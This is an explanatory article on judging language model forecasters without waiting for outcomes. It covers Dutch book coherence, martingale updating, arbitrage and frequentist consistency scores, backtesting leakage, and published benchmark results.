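# Arbitrage and Temporal Consistency Tests of Language Model Forecasters

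## How a probability forecast can be tested before the outcome is known

A language model forecaster is a large language model, together with its prompt and any tools such as web search, that gives a probability for a question about the future. The usual way to judge a forecaster is to wait for the outcomes and compare its probabilities with them. Arbitrage and temporal consistency tests do not require outcomes, because they check whether the forecaster's probabilities for related questions, or for one question at different times, are consistent with each other.

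Suppose a forecaster gives party A a 60% chance of winning the most seats in an election and, in answer to a separate question, gives party B a 60% chance too. Only one party can win the most seats. If each probability is treated as a price, the forecaster pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A wins, and another 60 cents for the same kind of ticket on B. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20. If A or B wins, the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. If a third party wins, the bettor keeps all $1.20. The bettor can therefore tell before the election, without any opinion about who will win, that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

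### Probabilities as betting prices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti introduced this way of reading probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard set-up, in which a bet on a claim H with stake S costs qS and returns S if H is true. The buyer gains S − qS if H is true and loses qS if it is false. The argument equates the bettor's degree of belief in H with q, the price per dollar of stake at which the bettor should be willing to take either side.

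A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair at the forecaster's own prices, that together lose the forecaster money whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, a set of prices is open to a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the rules of probability. These rules require that no price is negative, that a bet paying one dollar on a certainty costs one dollar, and that the price of "H1 or H2", where the two exclude each other, equals the sum of their separate prices. De Finetti called prices that allow no Dutch book coherent. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse half of the theorem, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss against prices that obey the rules. A coherent set of forecasts is therefore one that a single probability distribution could produce.

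Philosophers still disagree about what a Dutch book proves, since nobody has to bet and a careless bookmaker could take the wrong side and give the incoherent party a sure gain. Many therefore treat the guaranteed loss as a sign of inconsistent beliefs, whether or not anyone bets, and a test of language models needs no more than that. However, a person who assigns 50% to a mathematical theorem is open to a Dutch book, even though 50% may be sensible for someone who has not seen the proof. Consistency checks are therefore easiest to justify when the logical relation is plain from the wording of the questions, as with a claim and its negation. Researchers also measure incoherence by the size of the guaranteed profit, using a formula for small groups of questions and linear programming for whole sets.

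### Coherence and accuracy

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule can measure the forecast's accuracy. Let p be the forecast probability and y the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is (p − y)², averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The logarithmic score is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and higher is better. A forecast of 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not; its logarithmic scores, with natural logarithms, are −0.11 and −2.30. The two rules treat extreme errors differently, since a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of negative infinity.

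Both rules reward honest probabilities. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The second term does not depend on the forecast, and it makes scores hard to compare between sets of questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 and looks clearly better.

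Coherence is a different property from accuracy. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of rain in Bergen every day, and 99% for no rain, is perfectly coherent and nearly useless. The reverse can happen too, as another example from Paleka and colleagues shows with a little added arithmetic. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and one of them will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal 1%, which sums to 100%. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95, which sums to 97.5%. Against the informed forecaster, a bettor can buy all hundred tickets for 97.5 cents and collect $1. Yet if a front-runner wins, the informed and slightly incoherent forecaster has a mean Brier score of 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the coherent one. (Paleka and colleagues use the example to criticise calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed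 frequencies, on which the uninformed forecaster does perfectly.)

De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better Brier score however the questions resolve. For example, lowering the forecasts for the two parties from 60% each to 50% each reduces the mean Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 if A or B wins, and from 0.36 to 0.25 if neither does. The gain may be tiny, though, and the coherent forecasts may still be far from the truth.

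### How beliefs should move

The bets so far all use prices from a single moment. A further rule governs how a probability may change. Let A be an event, and suppose the forecaster will soon learn which one of several results e has turned up. A forecaster who updates by the rules of probability will then hold P(A given e). Before the result arrives, the average of these possible future beliefs, each weighted by the chance of its result, is

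Σ P(e) × P(A given e) = Σ P(A and e) = P(A).

Under the law of total expectation, the expected future belief about a yes-or-no event equals the present belief. Mathematicians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale.

Suppose a forecaster gives a new drug a 50% chance of approval and is waiting for a trial result. A favourable result has an 80% chance if the drug will be approved and a 40% chance if it will not. The overall chance of a favourable result is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

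| Trial result | Chance of the result | Belief afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 | 0.4 |
| Unfavourable | 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Average belief afterwards | | | 0.5 |

The belief is more likely to rise than to fall, but a fall would be larger. This is consistent with the martingale property, which requires the expected change to be zero. A forecaster whose belief will on average be 0.6 tomorrow should already be at 0.6 today.

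A betting argument also supports this rule. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology describes an agent who puts the chance of T at 1/5 and the chance of S given T at 1/2, but who will move to 0.6 on S after learning T. A bookmaker sells the agent a 10-cent ticket on T for 2 cents, and buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a $1 ticket on S that counts only if T is true. If T is false, the agent loses 2 cents. If T is true, the agent gains 8 cents on the first ticket, then buys a $1 ticket on S for 60 cents. The payouts of the two tickets on S cancel, but the agent loses the 10-cent difference in price, for a total loss of 2 cents.

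The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the scheme works only if the bookmaker knows beforehand how the agent will update. The rule can also fail when an agent forgets. A person who ate spaghetti last night is nearly certain of it today, but she can foresee that in a year she will put the chance at about 10%, the share of evenings on which she eats it. Her belief will change predictably even though her reasoning now is sound. Something similar can happen to a model that answers in a new session with different search results in its prompt, because it may no longer have the material behind its earlier answer.

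The derivation of the martingale property weights each possible result by the forecaster's own probability for it, but a test on real updates weights results by how often they actually occur. If these trials come out favourable 90% of the time, the forecaster in the table will update without error and still end up, on average, at 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625. Predictable drift over many questions can therefore come from faulty updating or from wrong expectations about the evidence, while a single large update is not evidence of either.

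### Three meanings of "across time"

Researchers use "consistency across time" for three different tests, and the martingale property applies to only two of them.

A tester can ask about the same event by several dates in one sitting. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, lists among its examples a question about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The question has been used in ForecastBench, a public benchmark on which language models forecast real events. A forecaster who is also asked about a landing by 2035 must give it at least as high a probability, since anyone who lands by 2030 has landed by 2035. Only the dates in the questions differ, so the check needs only ordinary logic, and a forecaster can fail it with one pair of answers.

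The tester can also ask the 2030 question today and again next month, after a rocket test has succeeded or failed. The probability should change because there is new evidence, so only the pattern over many questions can reveal a fault.

A test can also compare the probability a model gives immediately with the one it gives after written reasoning. Nothing new has happened in the world between the two answers, but the reasoning may raise considerations that the first answer left out. The average change in probability should not be predictable from the first answer. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures departures from this by regressing the change in probability on the initial probability; under the martingale property, the slope is zero.

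### Why outcomes are not enough

Some questions resolve too late to help judge today's models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) describes a question about whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. One company's system gave 7%, another's gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same mistake, and nobody will know before 2040. Even for questions that resolve sooner, a live test can take months or years, and by then developers have replaced the model.

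The common shortcut is backtesting, in which a tester gives the model only what people knew at some past date and asks about events that have since resolved. Paleka and colleagues show that the answers can leak in several ways, including through the choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a yes could not yet have resolved, and a forecaster who knows the date of the test can infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark, and at least 10% in another, leaked their answers in a related way. Questions that a model writes afterwards from news articles also contain clues to their answers, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

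Search tools also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page, apparently from that January, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded in October 2024. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only in 2021. Filtering by publication date can't prevent the second kind of leak, because the search ranking reflects later knowledge.

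A model's stated training cutoff is not a firm limit on its training data either. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues allow that this may have been a guess, because the press had discussed a visit in October. They also say they have no proof that such leaks raised published scores, but argue that nobody can rule it out. Remedies include keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the day of the test. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) covers how to measure leakage and adjust scores for it. Consistency checks avoid the problem entirely when testers apply them to open questions, such as questions about 2040, because there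 is no answer yet to leak.

### How well models forecast in late 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, were still more accurate than the best model on ForecastBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). A linear extrapolation projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

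In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from Google DeepMind and xAI. These values mean that the test found no significant difference in accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

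*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasting services, objected that the human forecasters of 2024 had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update. It also raised the possibility that entrants copy market prices. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, entrants may see the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reported that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have done by repeating the price, and that none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. The entries that did not demonstrably beat the price included the superforecasters, who had also seen it. Models may well match superforecasters, but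 on these questions neither group adds much to the market price.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a comparison that is cleaner in one respect, because the bots cannot see the professional forecasters' answers. For a question that resolves yes, Metaculus defines the head-to-head score as 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots averaged −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the average was −0.26 by the summer of 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

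On ordinary questions, the best systems are about level with the best people. They seem weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely A is if B happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that experts still placed them below top superforecasters in November 2026. Outcomes are also least useful for testing conditional forecasts, because a forecast cannot be scored if its condition is never met.

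## Scoring small groups of related questions by arbitrage profit

The easiest inconsistencies to find involve two to four questions whose logical relation is plain from the wording. A tester asks the model each question separately and then checks whether the answers are consistent. It is harder to judge whether one kind of inconsistency is worse than another, such as whether giving 60% to both an event and its negation is worse than giving a faulty conditional probability. The first tests of language model forecasters had no good way to make this comparison, and researchers developed the arbitrage score while trying to find one.

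### Four early checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing models by looking for answers that contradict each other. They wanted a test that would still work if models one day outperformed every human judge and nobody could mark their answers right or wrong. They tried it on chess programs, legal judgments and forecasts. For the forecasts, they put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and took the median of several answers to reduce random variation.

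They used four checks. The first required the forecasts for a question, such as "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?", and its negation to sum to 1. The second required different wordings of a question to get the same forecast. The third used quantities that can move in only one direction over time. The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower, so a model's estimates for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 must never decrease for the number of climbers or increase for the record time. The fourth used Bayes' rule, under which P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both products are the probability that A and B both happen.

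Each check had its own violation score between 0 and 1. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if its score was above 0.2.

| Check | Violation score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Gap between P(A) and 1 − P(not A) | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest gap between two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities over time | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between dates and estimates | 42.0% | 16.0% |
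| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between the two products | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three checks but only slightly more consistent on Bayes' rule. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in a control experiment that repeated each question four times in identical words. Fluri and colleagues took the Bayes' rule results as a sign that complex checks might still expose mistakes after models had mastered the simple ones.

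That inference is weaker than it looks, because a score of 0.2 means something different in each row. The score for Bayes' rule is a square root, so the two products need to differ by only 0.04 to count as a strong violation, while the sum of the forecasts in a negation pair has to differ from 1 by 0.2. The score for quantities depends only on the order of the estimates. If they dip once between two neighbouring dates, the score is 0.05 whether the dip is one climber or ten thousand. The negation score is also the same for forecasts of 50% and 60% as for forecasts of 89% and 1%, because both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. But in the second pair, the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, which is eleven times the 1% given directly.

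In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a method from psychology to combine models' probability judgments about 24 pairs of events into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The larger models' sums deviated less from zero, but no model was fully coherent, and the deviations followed the same pattern as those of human subjects.

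### From single questions to groups

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate scores with two general ones and automated question writing.

The team started from two sets of yes-or-no questions. The first had 242 questions, after filtering, from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, all of which had resolved between May and August 2024. For the second, a model wrote questions from news articles. Such questions mostly resolve yes, so a model also wrote variants with one or two details changed, such as turning a question about India's winter harvest of wheat and rapeseed into one about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane. This produced 2,621 questions that resolved in July and August 2024. The team collected the outcomes to compare consistency with accuracy, but the consistency checks do not use them.

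GPT-4o then built groups of related questions by negating a question P or by combining two questions P and Q into new ones such as "P and Q" or "Q given P". In one group, the questions are whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen.

Pairing questions at random would produce absurd ones, such as how likely SpaceX is to reach a $200 billion valuation if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. To avoid this, a model rated 2,000 possible combinations from 0 to 10 for how sensible it would be to ask about them together, and the team kept the highest-rated ones. Another model call rejected groups that lacked the intended logical relation, for example when the detailed resolution criteria of a supposed negation did not cover every case in which P is false.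 This filter matters because a faulty group can make a perfectly coherent forecaster appear incoherent.

Each forecaster answered every question separately. It saw the question's title, resolution criteria and dates, but not the other questions in the group, so it could not adjust its answers to make them consistent. The team tested eight models, some of them both with and without an instruction to reason before answering. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each of the ten checks below. F(P) is the forecast for P.

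| Check | Questions | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not P | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, the same question reworded | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P; Q, which must be true if P is | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| AndOr | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) |
| And | P; Q; P and Q | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) |
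| Or | P; Q; P or Q | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q) and at most their sum |
| But | P; Q but not P; P or Q | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Cond | P; Q given P; P and Q | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| CondCond | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

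"Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030?" and the same question for 2035 would form a Consequence group. The ten do not include estimates of quantities over time, as in the Everest example, because every forecast here is a probability.

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks and fails only But, Cond and CondCond, so a good result on a single check is weak evidence of coherence. Passing many small checks does not make a whole set of forecasts coherent either. Suppose one of three candidates must win, and a forecaster gives each of them a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. The forecaster passes the negation check for each candidate, yet a bettor can sell it three tickets, each paying $1 if a different candidate wins, for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) contrasts selected checks like these with a test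 based on de Finetti's theorem, which covers everything the rules of probability imply for the forecasts collected.

### Profit against a market maker

The bettor in the election example traded at fixed prices, which would allow an infinite profit from the slightest incoherence if the same trade were repeated forever. A usable score therefore has to limit the trade. One way is to cap the total stake, which suits large sets of forecasts. Paleka and colleagues instead let the prices move as the bettor trades.

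The arbitrage score treats the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a trading scheme that the economist Robin Hanson proposed for prediction markets. Suppose a trader moves the price of a question from the forecaster's probability, p₀, to the trader's own, p₁. If the question resolves yes, the trader's profit in dollars is log p₁ − log p₀, with natural logarithms. If it resolves no, the profit is log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀). Either amount can be negative. In both cases, the profit equals the trader's logarithmic score minus the forecaster's.

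The trader now chooses a new price for every question in the group. Logic allows only some combinations of answers, and the trader looks at the worst of them. The arbitrage score is the largest profit that the trader can be sure of even then:

arbitrage score = max over new prices p, of min over possible outcomes, of Σ [log score of pᵢ − log score of the forecast for question i].

A conditional question counts for nothing if its condition turns out false. If the forecasts are coherent, the trader can do no better than leave the prices alone, and the score is zero. Otherwise the trader's prices are themselves a coherent set of forecasts that is certain to get a better total logarithmic score than the original set. De Finetti's result about the Brier score, described earlier, has the same form. (Paleka and colleagues also used the trader's prices to build a corrected forecaster, ArbitrageForecaster.)

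For a negation pair, the score has an exact formula. Let f be the forecast for P and g the forecast for not-P. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. Adding up the profits on the two questions gives

if P is true: 2 log p − log f − log(1 − g)

if P is false: 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) − log g.

The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

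p / (1 − p) = √(f(1 − g)) / √((1 − f)g).

To shorten this, write a for √(f(1 − g)) and b for √((1 − f)g). Then p = a/(a + b). Since log f + log(1 − g) is 2 log a, the profit if P is true becomes 2 log(a/(a + b)) − 2 log a, and the a's cancel:

arbitrage score = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

The sum inside the logarithm equals 1 when f and g add up to 1, and is smaller in every other case.

| Forecasts for P and not-P | Sum | Trader's price for P | Arbitrage score |
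|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.449 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.500 | 0.041 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.966 | 0.057 |

In the second row, the trader lowers the price of both questions from the forecast of 0.6 to 0.5. This earns log(0.5/0.4), about 22 cents, on the question that resolves no and loses log(0.6/0.5), about 18 cents, on the one that resolves yes. The trader therefore makes the 4 cents of profit shown in the table whichever way the event goes.

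The sums of the first and third pairs are both 0.1 away from 1, but the third pair's score is more than five times as high. In the first pair, the direct forecast for P is 50%, and the forecast for not-P implies 40%. The corresponding odds are 1 to 1 and 2 to 3, which differ by a factor of 1.5. In the third pair, the direct forecast is 89% and the implied one is 99%. Those odds are about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1, which differ by a factor of 12. A fair price for insurance against P being false would be eleven times as high at 89% as at 99%. Because the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily, a trader can gain more from correcting a disagreement near 0 or 1 than from correcting an equally large one near 50%.

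If the two answers imply probabilities for P that differ by a small amount d, near some value p, the arbitrage score is approximately d² / (4p(1 − p)). Doubling the gap quadruples the score, as in the first two rows, and for a given gap the score grows as p approaches 0 or 1.

The other checks work the same way. Paraphrase uses the negation formula, with the forecast for the second wording in place of 1 − g. For Cond, the score compares the product F(P) × F(Q given P) with the direct forecast for "P and Q". If a forecaster gives 40% to P, 50% to Q given P and 30% to "P and Q", the product is 20% and the score is 0.013. Most of the remaining checks have no convenient formula, so a program starts from the forecaster's prices and gradually adjusts them all to raise the trader's profit equally in every possible outcome, until no further gain is possible.

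### How much inconsistency to tolerate

Under the strict definition, a forecaster is either coherent or open to a Dutch book. Nearly every language model would fail, because the same model may give a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next. The arbitrage score gives small inconsistencies little weight because it depends on the square of the gap. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 for an event and its negation score only about 0.0001. Paleka and colleagues count a group as a violation when its score reaches 0.01, which is about the score of the pair (0.5, 0.6). This cut-off is arbitrary, but it is the same for all ten checks, and the average score does not depend on it.

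Their second measure, the frequentist metric, starts from a model of noise. Imagine a forecaster that runs 400 simulations of the future for every question and reports the share in which the event happens. It runs new simulations each time, so its answers for P and not-P will rarely sum to exactly 1. Near 50%, each answer has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and their sum has one of about 3.5 points. The metric measures how far the actual forecasts depart from the rule relative to this kind of error. For negation it is

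|f + g − 1| / √(f(1 − f) + g(1 − g) + 0.001),

where the small constant prevents division by zero. A group fails when the metric exceeds 0.129. The simulating forecaster would go over that limit by chance about 1% of the time. The pair (0.5, 0.59) just passes, with 0.128. The three pairs in the table above score 0.14, 0.29 and 0.30, so all of them fail, and the metric ranks them in the same order as the arbitrage score does.

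For negation, the two measures are nearly equivalent, since the square of the frequentist metric is roughly twice the arbitrage score. They can differ on more complicated checks. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the But check on 60% of question groups from the forecasting platforms by the arbitrage threshold and on 79% by the frequentist threshold.

The figure of 400 simulations only sets how strict the test is. Paleka and colleagues did not estimate it from the variability of any real model, so neither measure can distinguish a model with unstable answers from one with stable answers that contradict each other. Instability can have a large effect on the score. If a model's answers scatter around a coherent value near 50% with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the scatter alone will produce an average arbitrage score of about 0.01 on negation pairs.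 Averaging several answers would remove most of this effect.

### The expected-evidence check

The last check in the table applies the martingale property at a single moment. The forecaster gives a probability for each possible answer to another question, along with the forecast it would make after learning that answer.

In the earlier drug example, P is approval, Q is a favourable trial, and the probabilities of approval after the trial average 50%. If a forecaster gives the same answers about the trial but currently puts the chance of approval at 60%, its answers imply that this estimate will fall by ten points on average. Its frequentist metric is 0.16, above the limit.

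The check uses the forecaster's own weights, unlike a test on real updates, so a forecaster can greatly overestimate the chance of a favourable trial result and still pass. It also involves no new evidence, so it cannot show whether the model's forecast after a favourable result would match the conditional forecast it gave beforehand.

Some groups are also weaker tests than the formula implies. In one, P is that the global space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Q is that the Democrats will win a majority in the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterm elections. The election should hardly affect the industry's revenue, so a sensible forecaster will give nearly the same probability for P under either election result or with no condition. In practice, this group mainly tests whether extra words in the question change the forecast.

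Newer models can apply the rule well when the prompt contains the necessary evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources that now disagree about a factory closure. Separate prompts asked for the probability of the closure, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of the closure if that source was careful and if it was careless. The direct answer differed from the weighted average of the two conditional answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were close to zero on simpler problems that stated every probability. They were mostly larger when the records used words like "usually", and largest for several models when the event combined several claims.

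Potash also repeated some of the problems in three wordings to separate noise from contradictions that persist across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6 percentage points near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging over several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps varied just as much but centered on nonzero values, which averaging would not remove. The prompts contained everything relevant, so these were not forecasting questions. A model that has to search for evidence may find different articles for each question in a group, which adds another source of inconsistency.

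### What models have scored

The 2024 rates below are the share of groups with an arbitrage score of at least 0.01. They cover o1-mini on both sets of resolved questions and GPT-4o, which reasoned before answering, on a third set of questions that resolve in 2028.

| Check | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
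| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

More than half of o1-mini's negation pairs were at least as inconsistent as forecasts of 50% for a question and 60% for its negation. The lower rates for Consequence and And do not show that the model understood those relations better. Both rules are inequalities, so they accept a wide range of answers, whereas an equation like Negation's accepts only one value once the other forecast is fixed. A forecaster answering at random would satisfy Consequence half the time.

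o1-mini failed the Negation and Paraphrase checks at almost the same rate. The two scores have the same form, so similar rates would be expected if the model handled "not" correctly but gave a different probability each time it was asked about the event. The rates in the table cannot confirm this explanation because they do not separate noise from stable contradictions. The results for GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model without built-in reasoning, are consistent with it. On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed less often than o1-mini on Negation (43%) and Paraphrase (27%), but more often on Cond (88%) and CondCond (85%). Long reasoning may have helped o1-mini with conditional probabilities while making its answers to simple questions less stable.

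The 2028 questions form a separate benchmark. Models wrote and filtered 900 questions dated October 2024, such as whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years running, or whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The team built 300 groups for each check, or 3,000 in all. A developer could train a model to pass these particular groups, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some of them secret in a future version. The benchmark is also partly out of date, because the midterm elections in the expected-evidence example are over and a model with up-to-date search results no longer needs to forecast them. The benchmark can measure forecasting skill only if consistency is linked to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found such a link on the resolved questions, but it was much stronger for some checks than for others.

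Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, later trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the outcomes of questions generated from news. They reported that its long-term predictions became much more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' test.

In November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used simpler scores on a stronger system, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a search tool, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Another model wrote related questions for these, including negations, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains of nested events, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately.

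Its forecasts for an event and the event's negation should sum to 1, but they missed by a mean squared error of 0.047, equivalent to every pair missing by about 22 percentage points. For comparison, the pair (0.5, 0.6), which lies on the 2024 threshold, has a squared error of 0.01. A few very large misses may account for much of the error, since squaring gives them extra weight. The error was almost five times as high on questions from prediction markets (0.077) as on questions from economic and other datasets (0.016). Forecasts for nested events were more consistent, with an average violation of about 2 points per step in the chain. Poorly written questions are unlikely to explain the results, because the researchers read 50 groups of each kind that had passed their automatic filter and found no faulty ones.

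*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, found that most of the models it covers did very well on two similar checks. One was for outcomes that exclude each other, and the other was for outcomes where one implies another, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000 and above $200,000 at the end of 2026. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' results, but the checks compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed outcomes of a single event. A model that can see the whole list can make its probabilities consistent even if its estimate for each one is unstable. Yuan and colleagues ask their questions separately, which prevents this. It is also closer to how people use forecasters, since someone who asks about a 5% margin today may not have asked about a 1% margin yesterday.

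## Searching a whole set of forecasts for a Dutch book

Small checks can also miss inconsistencies that involve more forecasts than the earlier example of three candidates. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes. If this is true, every patient has at least one gene from each pair. The doctor is therefore certain of three claims about the next patient: that gene 1 or gene 2 is present, that gene 1 or gene 3 is present, and that gene 2 or gene 3 is present. Studies find each gene in 60% of patients, so the doctor makes three more forecasts, giving each gene a 60% chance of being present in the next patient.

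Any five of these six forecasts are coherent, but the six together are not. If all three "or" claims are certain, every patient has at least two of the genes, so the probabilities of the three genes must sum to at least 2. They sum to 1.8. A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on each gene from the doctor for 60 cents and sell the doctor a $1 ticket on each "or" claim for $1, which puts the bettor $1.20 ahead before the test results arrive. If the patient has two genes, the bettor collects $2 and pays out $3. If the patient has one, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $2. The bettor keeps 20 cents in both cases, and the full $1.20 if the patient has none of the genes or all three. Yet each pair of genes passes the Or check from Paleka and colleagues' list, because 100% lies between 60% and 120%.

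### The most profitable set of bets

To catch such cases, Andrews proposes searching all possible bets at once. If the search finds no guaranteed profit, then by de Finetti's theorem no other consistency check on the same answers can find a fault. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) ran this search on forecasts of stock returns.

The search starts from a list of atoms, the most detailed outcomes that the events can distinguish. Let z be a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns, and take three events: z falls between −1 and 0, z falls between 0 and 1, and z falls between −1 and 1. These events distinguish three atoms: z between −1 and 0, z between 0 and 1, and z outside both ranges. The incidence matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 where the event happens in that atom.

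| Event | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 | z elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: from −1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

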